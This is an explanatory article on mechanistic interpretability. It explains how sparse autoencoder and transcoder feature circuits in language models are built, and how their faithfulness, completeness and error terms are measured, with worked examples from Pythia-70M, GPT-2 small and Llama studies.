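# How complete feature circuits are: faithfulness, completeness and the share of behavior left to error terms

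## Feature circuits and the error terms they carry

Feature circuits come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. A feature circuit explains one behavior of a language model, usually a narrow one such as putting "is" and not "are" after a singular noun, as a small network of connected features. Features are directions in the model's internal state that a second, separately trained model has picked out, and people can often describe them in a few words. The second model never reproduces the first one exactly, and whatever it misses stays in the circuit as an error term, a piece of the original computation that nobody has described. A circuit may therefore reproduce a behavior very well and still explain little of it, if most of the effect runs through error terms.

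### From activations to features

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers read. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one of these points for one token, such as the output of an attention block or the residual stream after the third layer.

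Interpreting neurons one at a time, by looking for what makes each one activate strongly, tends to work poorly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favor superposition as the explanation, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as only a few features are active at once.

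If the hypothesis is right, the thing to look for is a large set of directions of which any given activation vector uses only a handful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set, which researchers call a dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with 64 features for each dimension of the activation vector. For an activation vector x, each SAE gives the decomposition

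x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where each vᵢ is a feature (a vector of length 1), fᵢ(x) is the number that measures how active the feature is on this input, b is a bias that stays the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the error term. Everything before ε(x) is the reconstruction, usually written x̂. Training penalizes the size of the error and also the sum of the feature activations, and the second penalty drives most activations to zero. The two pull against each other, since a dictionary that used more features at a time could leave a smaller error but would be harder to read.

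A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the error term is calculated. Let x = (3.0, 0.9) and b = (0.1, 0.2), and let two features be active: v₁ = (1, 0) with activation 2, and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with activation 1. The reconstruction is b + 2v₁ + v₂ = (2.7, 1.0), so the error term is (0.3, −0.1). Adding the error term back gives x exactly, however good or bad the dictionary is, so a circuit that includes error terms can match the original model exactly even when its features are poor.

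Raters in a study by Marks and colleagues found features easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The raters were not a random sample, since they came from a Slack channel of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Researchers dispute whether neurons are as bad a basis for circuits as this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of the right kind of MLP neuron can be as small as circuits of SAE features, and neurons leave no error term.

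In the Pythia-70M dictionaries, the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance of the activations, but variance is a poor guide to how much the behavior depends on the missing part. Marks and colleagues also replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text, as a fraction of the damage from setting the activations to zero. The layer 2 MLP dictionary explained 99% of the variance and recovered 88% of the loss, meaning that its reconstruction did 12% of that damage. The layer 1 MLP dictionary explained only 85% of the variance but recovered 95% of the loss. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also distinguishes variance explained from effect on the model's predictions, and adds that the error has predictable structure, unlike random noise.

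### Transcoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one point but not how the model gets from that point to the next, which matters when the step between them is an MLP. Suppose one feature before an MLP is active on plural nouns, and another after it promotes "are". Both features are spread over very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can measure how strongly the first feature drives the second on a particular sentence, but the result may change with the sentence.

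Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this by training a sparse model to imitate the MLP itself. Their transcoder takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training pushes TC(x) toward the MLP's true output while keeping z sparse. The error term is now MLP(x) − TC(x), the part of the layer's output that the imitation gets wrong. In return, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one splits into two factors: the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, and the dot product of the vector it writes with the vector the later feature reads, which does not. If that dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5, in any sentence. (Contributions that pass through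 attention also depend on where the model attends.) The features do not seem to be less readable for it. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, the researchers judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

When each layer has its own transcoder, a signal tends to pass through a chain of similar features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where per-layer transcoders produce a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is designed to shorten these chains. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so in this example the whole chain collapses into features in layer 1. On a similar capital-city prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps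 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a single missing feature. But a CLT has a different causal structure from the model it imitates. In the Copenhagen case, the per-layer graph also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the CLT does not show it.

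### Circuits, tasks and metrics

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a computational graph whose nodes are terms in its computation and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behavior. Their nodes were attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. They found 26 heads in GPT-2 small that are mainly responsible for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

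Marks and colleagues keep the definition but change the nodes. Because the SAE decomposition is exact, they can write it into the model's computation wherever they have an SAE without changing the output. Each feature and each error term at each token position then becomes a node. A feature node holds one number, while an error node holds an entire vector, which may mix many unrelated things and still counts as one node.

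Error nodes also behave differently in the two main lines of work. In the circuits of Marks and colleagues, an error node can have incoming edges, so researchers can trace which earlier features affect it. Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, which describe a single prompt and use transcoder features in place of the MLPs. Their error nodes have only outgoing edges, so the errors "pop out of nowhere", as they put it, and tracing a path backwards has to stop at any error node it reaches.

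A task metric turns the behavior into a number. The running example of Marks and colleagues is a pair of inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the metric

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

where P is the probability the model gives to the next word. Say the model gives "is" 20% and "are" 2% after "The teacher" (these figures are invented). Then m = ln(0.02/0.20) ≈ −2.3. After "The teachers", with 24% for "are" and 3% for "is", m ≈ 2.1. The gap between two log probabilities equals the gap between the two logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities, so the logit difference that Arora and colleagues use is the same quantity up to its sign. The metric ignores every other word. A circuit can score perfectly on it and have nothing to do with why the model expects a verb at all.

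### Ablation and the indirect effect

Researchers test whether a node matters by overwriting its value and running the rest of the model as usual. Overwriting a node to remove its information is called ablation, and there is more than one possible replacement value.

Zero ablation sets the node to 0. Wang and colleagues object that 0 is arbitrary and that later parts of the network may rely on the node's average value as a kind of constant. They also found the results noisy, and they used mean ablation, which replaces the node's value with its average over a reference dataset. This removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, so the choice of dataset determines which information is removed. Resample ablation uses the node's value on another input.

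Ablation methods can give different values even for one feature. Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones. Zero ablation sets it to its value for singular subjects, so it is not neutral for a task about number. Mean ablation over equal numbers of both gives 1.5, a value that occurs with neither. Resampling gives 0 or 3, depending on the draw. For an error term, zero ablation amounts to running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction alone.

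The indirect effect measures one node by a deliberate kind of resampling. Run the model on a clean input, "The teacher", but set the node a to the value it takes on the paired input, "The teachers". The indirect effect is the resulting change in the metric:

IE = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input)

If setting the plural feature from 0 to 3 moves the probabilities to 15% for "is" and 6% for "are", the metric rises from −2.3 to about −0.9, so the indirect effect is 1.4. Each edge gets a similar score for the effect one node has on the metric through another.

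Measured this way, every node costs a separate run of the model on every pair of inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons in the models they study, and the dictionaries for a model of that size can be larger still. The usual remedy is attribution patching, which replaces the experiment with a straight-line estimate:

IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to a, at the clean value) × (a_patch − a_clean)

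One backward pass gives the slopes for all nodes, so two forward passes and one backward pass score every node. An error node's slope is a vector and the product is a dot product, so the whole error term gets a single score, as a feature does. Marks and colleagues hold the error constant while they take the features' slopes. Otherwise, because the error is computed as x − x̂, a change in a feature's activation would change x̂ and the error by opposite amounts, their sum would stay the same, and the feature's slope would be zero.

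A straight line can be a bad fit. If the slope in the example is 0.3 at the clean value and steeper further on, the estimate is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, but the true effect could be 1.4. When Marks and colleagues compared estimates with exact effects, attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. For their circuits they used integrated gradients, which takes the slope at ten points between the clean and the patched value. This requires more compute, but it was practical because Pythia-70M is small. *RelP* (2025) describes a later method that, like attribution patching, uses a single backward pass, but with modified rules for how the signal travels back through the nonlinear parts.

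Marks and colleagues average the scores over many input pairs. The circuit consists of the nodes, including error nodes, whose average score exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Lowering the threshold gives a larger circuit.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Each score is an estimate for a single node, so the selected nodes may not reproduce the behavior together. Researchers check this with two tests. In the first, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the task performance remains. In the second, they ablate only the circuit and take the same measurement. Both results are scaled so that 0 is the performance with every node ablated and 1 is the performance of the full model. A good circuit scores near 1 on the first test and near 0 on the second.

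A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are ablated. A circuit without the backups can perform the task by itself, but the model still performs part of it after that circuit is ablated.

The first result is usually called faithfulness and the second completeness. Readers can misread the second term because papers define it differently. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it contains all the nodes that perform the task. Marks and colleagues turned completeness into the score just described, with an ideal value of 0, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls their protocol standard. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also has an ideal value of 0 but computes a plain ratio of probabilities, without the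 correction for a fully ablated model. For Ameisen and colleagues, completeness is the share of the input to a graph's important nodes that does not come from error nodes, and its ideal value is 1. One of their CLT graphs has a completeness of 0.80, which is fairly good. On the score used by Marks and colleagues, 0.80 would be very poor, because the model would keep four fifths of its performance without the circuit.

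Below, "complement faithfulness" means the result of removing the circuit (ideal value 0), and "graph completeness score" means the measure used for attribution graphs (ideal value 1).

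## How faithfulness and completeness are calculated

### From sentence pairs to a circuit

The usual calculation comes from Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They start with four sets of contrastive pairs, in which the two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. In the simplest set, the subject comes last ("The parents"). In another, a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb ("The secretaries near the cars"). The other two sets use relative clauses. The next verb must agree with "athlete" after "The athlete that the managers like", but with "managers" after "The athlete that the managers". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the first of these wrong.

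Since the sentences in a set share a template, each token position plays the same role in all of them, so Marks and colleagues count the same feature at two positions as two nodes. For ordinary text with no template, they first add up a feature's effects over all positions, so the feature appears in the circuit only once.

The method averages each node's estimated indirect effect over the pairs before applying the threshold. A node that raises the metric by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half therefore has an average effect of 0 and is left out of the circuit, even though it affects the metric on every pair.

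Marks and colleagues also score the edges and draw the strong ones as arrows. But the faithfulness calculation uses only the nodes, and each node in the circuit receives all its input from the other nodes in the circuit, whether or not the diagram has an arrow between them. A good score is therefore evidence for the choice of nodes, not for the arrows.

### The ratio

To score a circuit C, Marks and colleagues run the model with every node outside C set to its average value at that token position, and then average the task metric m over the dataset. This number is m(C). They do the same with nothing ablated, which gives m(M), where M is the full model, and with everything ablated, which gives m(∅), the score of the empty circuit. Faithfulness is

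(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

For the complement M∖C, which is the model without the circuit, they ablate the nodes in C and leave the rest alone. Complement faithfulness is the same ratio with m(M∖C) in place of m(C):

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the metric is the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, and the four invented measurements are m(M) = 3.2, m(∅) = 0.2, m(C) = 2.6 and m(M∖C) = 0.5. The faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.2 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit alone recovers four fifths of the performance. The complement faithfulness is (0.5 − 0.2) / 3.0 = 0.1, so the model without the circuit keeps a tenth of it.

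Faithfulness and completeness are shares of a difference in log probabilities, and they can look different when converted back to probabilities. With a difference of 3.2, the full model gives the correct verb about 25 times the probability of the wrong one. With a difference of 2.6, the circuit gives it about 13 times the probability. Faithfulness can therefore be 0.8 even when the odds have fallen by almost half.

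Subtracting m(∅) keeps the circuit from getting credit for what the model does without information about the particular sentence. When every node is set to its average, the model still has some information about the task, because the averages come from sentences of the same kind, but it has none about whether this subject is singular or plural. If m(∅) were 1.6 and m(M) were 3.2, the plain ratio m(C)/m(M) would give the empty circuit a score of 0.5 instead of 0. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopts the formula of Marks and colleagues for the related reason that it gives the values 0 and 1 a fixed meaning.

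Faithfulness is overly sensitive to small changes in m(C) when the model is bad at the task, because the denominator, m(M) − m(∅), is small. If m(M) is only 0.5 and m(∅) is 0.2, a change of 0.15 in m(C) changes faithfulness by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the example above. Mueller and colleagues hold that a model should generally be able to do a task before anyone analyzes how it does it. GPT-2 small, one of the models in their benchmark, answers only 6% of their multiple-choice questions correctly, so its faithfulness score on that task would mean very little.

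Two further choices affect what the ratio covers. First, the scores come from held-out sentences rather than the ones used to select the nodes. Arora and colleagues, who reuse the agreement data, find a circuit with 300 pairs and score it on 40 others. Second, Marks and colleagues start the ablation at layer 2. Early layers tend to handle specific words, so a circuit found on sentences about teachers can lack the early features for "senator" and would then fail on held-out sentences about senators. Starting at layer 2 means the first two of Pythia-70M's six layers run normally even when the circuit contains none of their nodes, so the score does not test whether the circuit explains those layers.

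The score also depends on what replaces the ablated nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found it highly sensitive to seemingly small changes in the ablation method.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

The formula does not limit faithfulness to values between 0 and 1, although people describe it as a share. If m(C) in the example were 3.8, the faithfulness would be 3.6 / 3.0 = 1.2, so the circuit would do the task better than the full model. This can happen because models contain parts that work against the correct answer. When the circuit leaves these parts out, ablation removes their influence and the metric rises. In the agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues, some nodes push the model toward the wrong verb. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small, which they call negative name mover heads, that attend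 to the correct name and make it less likely. They speculate that this helps the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

Marks and colleagues apply the threshold to absolute values, so their circuits include strongly counterproductive nodes. Weakly counterproductive nodes fall below the threshold, and leaving out many of them can still push the score above 1.

Scores fall below 0 in the opposite case, when a circuit keeps the counterproductive nodes but drops the nodes that normally outweigh them. For example, m(C) might be −0.4, which means the circuit prefers the wrong verb, and the faithfulness is then −0.6 / 3.0 = −0.2. The complement's score can also fall below 0, when removing the circuit leaves mostly suppressing nodes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports many negative faithfulness values for GPT-2. The lowest, −0.85,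 is for a circuit tested on the same variant of the task it was found on.

Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics because researchers use it for two different purposes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from none of the model's edges to all of them, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and interpolate. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.8 over half of the size range and 1.2 over the other half. Its CPR is 1.0, the same as for a method whose circuits score exactly 1 at every size, but its CMD is 0.2 instead of 0.

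CPR is suited to finding the parts of a model that help it do a task, and CMD to explaining how the model does it. Papers on feature circuits nearly always claim to explain how the model does the task, so CMD fits them better. Under CMD, a faithfulness score of 1.2 counts against a circuit as much as 0.8, because the circuit has left out something the model does.

### A toy with two features

A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score or a perfect completeness score and still be missing something. Suppose a model has only two features, a and b, each equal to 1 when active and 0 when ablated, and the metric is the model's output. Both features are active, and a researcher proposes {a} as the circuit. The output could depend on the features in three simple ways: either one is enough, both are required, or their effects add.

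| Output | m(M) | m({a}) | m({b}) | Faithfulness of {a} | Complement faithfulness of {a} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if a or b is active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if both are active | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3a + b | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When either feature is enough, {a} has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its complement also has a faithfulness of 1, normally the worst possible value for a complement, because b produces the behavior just as well once a is removed. Someone who calculated only the faithfulness of {a} would miss this redundancy and conclude that a is the whole mechanism.

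When both features are required, the complement score for {a} looks perfect because ablating a destroys the behavior. A researcher who judged the circuit only by this removal test would be satisfied with {a}, even though {a} can do nothing alone and has a faithfulness of 0. The removal test is easy to pass if the task has a necessary step, since a circuit that contains only this step will pass. Still, people often treat it as the more demanding of the two tests, perhaps because breaking a behavior looks like strong causal evidence.

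In the additive case, the circuit {a} is partly right, and both scores show by how much. The scores always add up to 1 in a purely additive model, because the circuit and everything else together contribute the full performance. The sum is above 1 when nodes are redundant (here it is 2) and below 1 when they are jointly required (here it is 0). The scores from the worked example, 0.8 and 0.1, add up to 0.9, so about a tenth of the performance appears only when nodes inside and outside the circuit work together.

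The toy example sets ablated features to 0. Mean ablation can give different scores. If each feature is active on half of the inputs, its average is 0.5. If the model computes "both" as a + b − 1, with negative values set to zero, then {a} gives 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Faithfulness and completeness both become 0.5, so the effects of the two features appear to add even though the model strictly requires both.

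### The original criteria and the stricter test

Wang and colleagues introduced faithfulness, completeness and minimality in their study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name. They define F(C) as the average difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one when only the circuit C is running. A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where M is the full model. F(M) is 3.56, and their circuit of 26 heads comes within 0.46 of it, which they report as 87% of the model's performance. They calculate this percentage without subtracting the performance of a fully ablated model.

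They distrusted this number because ablating all the name mover heads at once, which copy the right name to the output, reduced the logit gap by only 5%, as backup heads took over. They added eight backup heads to the circuit, and they guess that these heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was closer to the full model, at a distance of 0.1. It would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion.

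Their completeness criterion is much stricter than complement faithfulness. For every subset K of the circuit, ablating K should have the same result in the circuit as in the full model, so that

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every K. If K is empty, this is the faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, the expression becomes |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which is the numerator of complement faithfulness apart from the sign. The two scores of Marks and colleagues therefore check the two extreme choices of K and none of those in between.

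The intermediate choices of K matter when the circuit contains a bottleneck. Suppose the toy example also has a feature r that records whether the subject is plural, and a and b can each pass this information to the verb. The model succeeds if r is active and at least one of a and b is. The circuit {r, a} works alone, so its faithfulness is 1. Its complement is {b}, which has nothing to pass on without r, so the complement faithfulness is 0. Both scores are perfect even though the circuit is missing b. Removing K = {a} leaves the circuit with only r, so it fails, while the model still has r and b and succeeds. The difference of 1 shows the omission. Real feature circuits very likely contain nodes like r, since a model has to detect the subject's number before it can use it. A complement faithfulness near 0 is therefore weaker evidence of completeness than the name suggests.

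The stricter test has too many subsets to check them all, about 67 million even if each of the 26 heads counts only once. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for bad cases in three ways: random subsets, whole classes of heads (all the name movers, for example) and a greedy search that built up K node by node to make the difference as large as possible. With random subsets and whole classes, the full circuit did well and the smaller one did clearly worse. The greedy search found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap, and both circuits did about equally badly on it. These subsets mostly mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not make much sense of them. The full circuit therefore failed the strictest test, and the result doesn't show which piece was missing.

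Minimality asks whether every node is needed. For each node v in the circuit there should be some subset K of the other nodes such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a big difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Choosing K makes it possible to detect the contribution of redundant nodes. In the toy example where either feature is enough, removing a from the circuit {a, b} changes nothing, so a looks useless. But if K = {b} is removed first, removing a takes the output from 1 to 0. Every node in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed this test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit gap.

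Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three criteria into statistical tests that need no search over subsets. They replaced faithfulness with a test of whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often across inputs, and completeness with a test of whether the scores of the model without the circuit are statistically independent of the full model's scores. A circuit can fail the second test even when complement faithfulness is 0, for instance if the model without the circuit has lost its average performance but still does slightly better on sentences where the full model does well.

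To test minimality, Shi and colleagues compare the effect of removing an edge from the circuit with the effect of removing an edge from a random path they have added to it, which they assume is useless. They ablate nothing else first, so two redundant edges would both look unnecessary. This may partly explain why the circuit of Wang and colleagues passes its own minimality test but fails this one. It also fails the other two tests. Of the six circuits Shi and colleagues tested, only two passed all three tests, and people had written both into a model by hand.

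Averaging over inputs can also hide a mismatch between the circuit and the model, whatever the choice of K. Suppose a circuit has a metric of 5.0 on half of the sentences and 1.4 on the other half, while the model has 3.2 on all of them. The averages agree, so the faithfulness is 1. The equal-wins test of Shi and colleagues would not detect the mismatch, since the circuit's metric is higher than the model's on half of the sentences. Another faithfulness measure they describe averages the absolute difference on each sentence, which gives 1.8 here. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related failure, in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on unseen prompts than another of the same size.

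### AND, OR and additive structure

The three rows of the toy correspond to the OR, AND and ADDER gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A gate is a node together with the nodes that feed into it. The paper's nodes are attention heads and MLPs, not dictionary features, and its circuits are sets of edges, but the same logic applies. The paper proves that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the inputs of every AND and ADDER gate and one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible score on the removal test contains all the inputs of every OR and ADDER gate and one input of each AND gate.

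They illustrate this with a model that has four parts and whose output is (A₁ and A₂) + (A₃ or A₄). The output is 2 when all four are active. The two formulas above, with ablated parts set to 0, give some possible circuits the following scores.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Complement faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 0.5 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 0.5 | 0 |
| A₁, A₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |

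Faithfulness and completeness can sum to 1 even when a model is not additive. The two scores for the circuit {A₁, A₃} sum to 1 only because half of an AND gate and half of an OR gate cancel out.

Chen and colleagues then examine which gates the usual search methods can find. Most methods use noising, which means running the model on the clean input and replacing activations with those from a corrupted input (in the agreement example, the sentence with the other number). Replacing one input of an AND gate breaks the gate, so noising finds all AND gates. Replacing one input of an OR gate has no effect, because the other input is still there. A greedy method that removes edges one at a time will therefore drop whichever input it tests first and keep the second, which has become essential. Two runs that test the edges in different orders can return different circuits, each perfectly faithful.

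Gradient-based estimates do worse because they score each edge while all the others keep their clean values, so both inputs of an OR gate score near zero and both drop out. The node scores of Marks and colleagues have the same problem, since they are calculated one node at a time with the rest of the model on the clean input. Their use of integrated gradients does not help, because the gradient stays near zero at all ten points. Redundancy in a real model is seldom exact, so the scores would be small rather than zero, but two features that back each other up can still both fall below the threshold even though the model relies on the pair.

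Denoising addresses this by starting from the corrupted run and restoring clean activations. Restoring one input of an OR gate is enough to bring the behavior back, so denoising finds all of the gate's inputs. It misses AND gates, where restoring one input has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising and add up the scores. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising circuit, additive edges that it missed are mislabeled as AND, so they keep the two circuits at about the same number of edges.

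They tested the combination on GPT-2 small with three tasks (names, agreement, and picking a later year than the one in the prompt), three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They measured completeness by how much the output changes when the circuit is removed, so higher is better, whereas lower is better for complement faithfulness. At equal size, removing the combined circuits changed the output more than removing the noising circuits did. The difference was largest for the gradient-based method, which should miss OR gates altogether.

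The combined circuits were also more reproducible. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which the circuits disagreed. For one method that learns which edges to keep, at 1,000 edges on the name task, noising circuits differed from each other by about 90 more edges than combined circuits did. One would expect this if noising picks one of several interchangeable edges more or less at random.

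In the name task, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always did the same job, such as several induction heads (heads that continue a repeated pattern) feeding one later head. The inputs of an AND gate usually did different jobs, all of which the later head needed. A systematic search can therefore also find the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found by accident after ablating the main heads. The additive gates contributed most to the output.

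Chen and colleagues regard their contribution as mainly theoretical, because for two of their three search methods the complete circuits are hardly more faithful than the ordinary ones. Their claim that any circuit is a combination of the three gates is also hard to reconcile with suppression. A head that lowers the probability of the right name is neither a backup nor a requirement, and it fits only if treated as an additive input with a negative sign. They propose combining the approach with sparse autoencoders as future work. In a feature circuit, a feature's redundant partner may well be an error term, which has no equivalent in the experiments on heads and MLPs.

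## What small feature circuits recover, compared with neurons

### The first comparison, on Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues used the agreement sentences to compare feature circuits with neuron circuits. They built both kinds from Pythia-70M with the same procedure and scored the part of each circuit from layer 2 onward on held-out sentences. A neuron circuit has no error terms because the neurons together make up the whole activation vector.

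Lowering the threshold step by step produced circuits of increasing size, and faithfulness was plotted against the number of nodes. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. In the removal test, ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

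These counts favor the features somewhat. Each error term counts as one node although it is a vector of 512 numbers, and Marks and colleagues say that one cannot fairly compare error nodes with neurons. They also drew the curves without error nodes, and faithfulness fell most when they left out those of the residual stream. The figure of 100 nodes also probably does not hold for every sentence structure. For "The athlete that the managers like", they chose a circuit small enough to label by hand, and its 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

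The removal result is partly expected, since detecting the subject's number is a necessary step. But it held even when Marks and colleagues left all the error terms in place, so the error terms were not enough for the task without those features. A good faithfulness score would not have established this.

*RelP* repeats the comparison with the same model, dictionaries and sentence templates, but leaves out the simplest of the four structures. It finds the circuits on 300 samples and scores them on 100 others. The scoring excludes the first third of each circuit, which in this six-layer model means starting at layer 2. The results are the same as before, with about 100 features recovering most of the performance and roughly 1,500 neurons recovering half. This agreement is good evidence that the measurement is repeatable, but because the model is the same, it is no evidence that other models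 behave this way.

### Which neurons

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes just before it. They trained their SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the neurons in the comparison are coordinates of those vectors. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinearity to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original width. Many researchers would reserve "neuron" for the entries just after the nonlinearity, which Arora and colleagues call MLP activations. Each coordinate of the MLP output is a mixture of all these entries.

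A circuit's size can depend heavily on whether its nodes are MLP activations or coordinates of the MLP output. Suppose one MLP neuron in Pythia-70M detects plural subjects, and raising its activation from 0 to 3 raises the metric by 3. The neuron writes along one direction in the MLP output, which has 512 coordinates. If that direction is spread evenly over the coordinates and later layers read the same direction, each coordinate carries 1/512 of the effect, or about 0.006. A circuit of MLP activations then needs one node to recover the whole effect, while a circuit of output coordinates needs 256 nodes to recover half of it.

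Individual coordinates of an MLP output also have no particular reason to mean anything. One could rotate the coordinate system of the residual stream, adjust all the matrices that write to it and read from it, and get a model that computes practically the same thing. Rotating the MLP activations would change the results, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the activations have a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this difference explains their results.

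They ran the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than a hundred times as large as Pythia-70M, with the four original sentence structures. They ranked the nodes of each kind with integrated gradients and built circuits of different sizes from the highest-ranking ones. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the activation vectors have dimensions. As in the original protocol, an error term could enter an SAE circuit as a single node.

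Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with comparable scores. This may be because the scores used to rank MLP activations were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few top nodes covered more of the total effect. The top-ranking output coordinates were also heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the top MLP activations came from throughout the model. A circuit of output coordinates therefore tends to consist of places where the verb form is already determined, and reveals little about how the model computes it.

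This explains most of features' apparent advantage over neurons in the first comparison, but it has not been checked on Pythia-70M itself. Llama's MLPs also differ from Pythia's in that each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. Arora and colleagues think such designs may have made MLP activations sparser, in which case the first comparison's result could be partly true of older models.

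### Better estimates and smaller neuron circuits

With integrated gradients, circuits built from MLP activations still had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by ranking the nodes with RelP instead, which modifies the backward pass through the nonlinear parts.

Estimates based on slopes can be misleading where a function bends. Llama's MLPs use a function called SiLU, which turns x into x·σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x ≈ −1.28 the output is about −0.28, but the slope is zero, so a slope-based estimate assigns zero effect to anything that acts through this point, even if the output affects the verb. RelP treats σ(x) as a fixed number, here about 0.22, so the function multiplies its input by 0.22 and the slope is no longer zero. It handles the model's normalization steps the same way, and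 Arora and colleagues also hold the attention weights fixed.

Products need a further correction. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, its value is 6, but slope times value gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first number and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second. These add up to 12, so every path through such a neuron would count double. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6.

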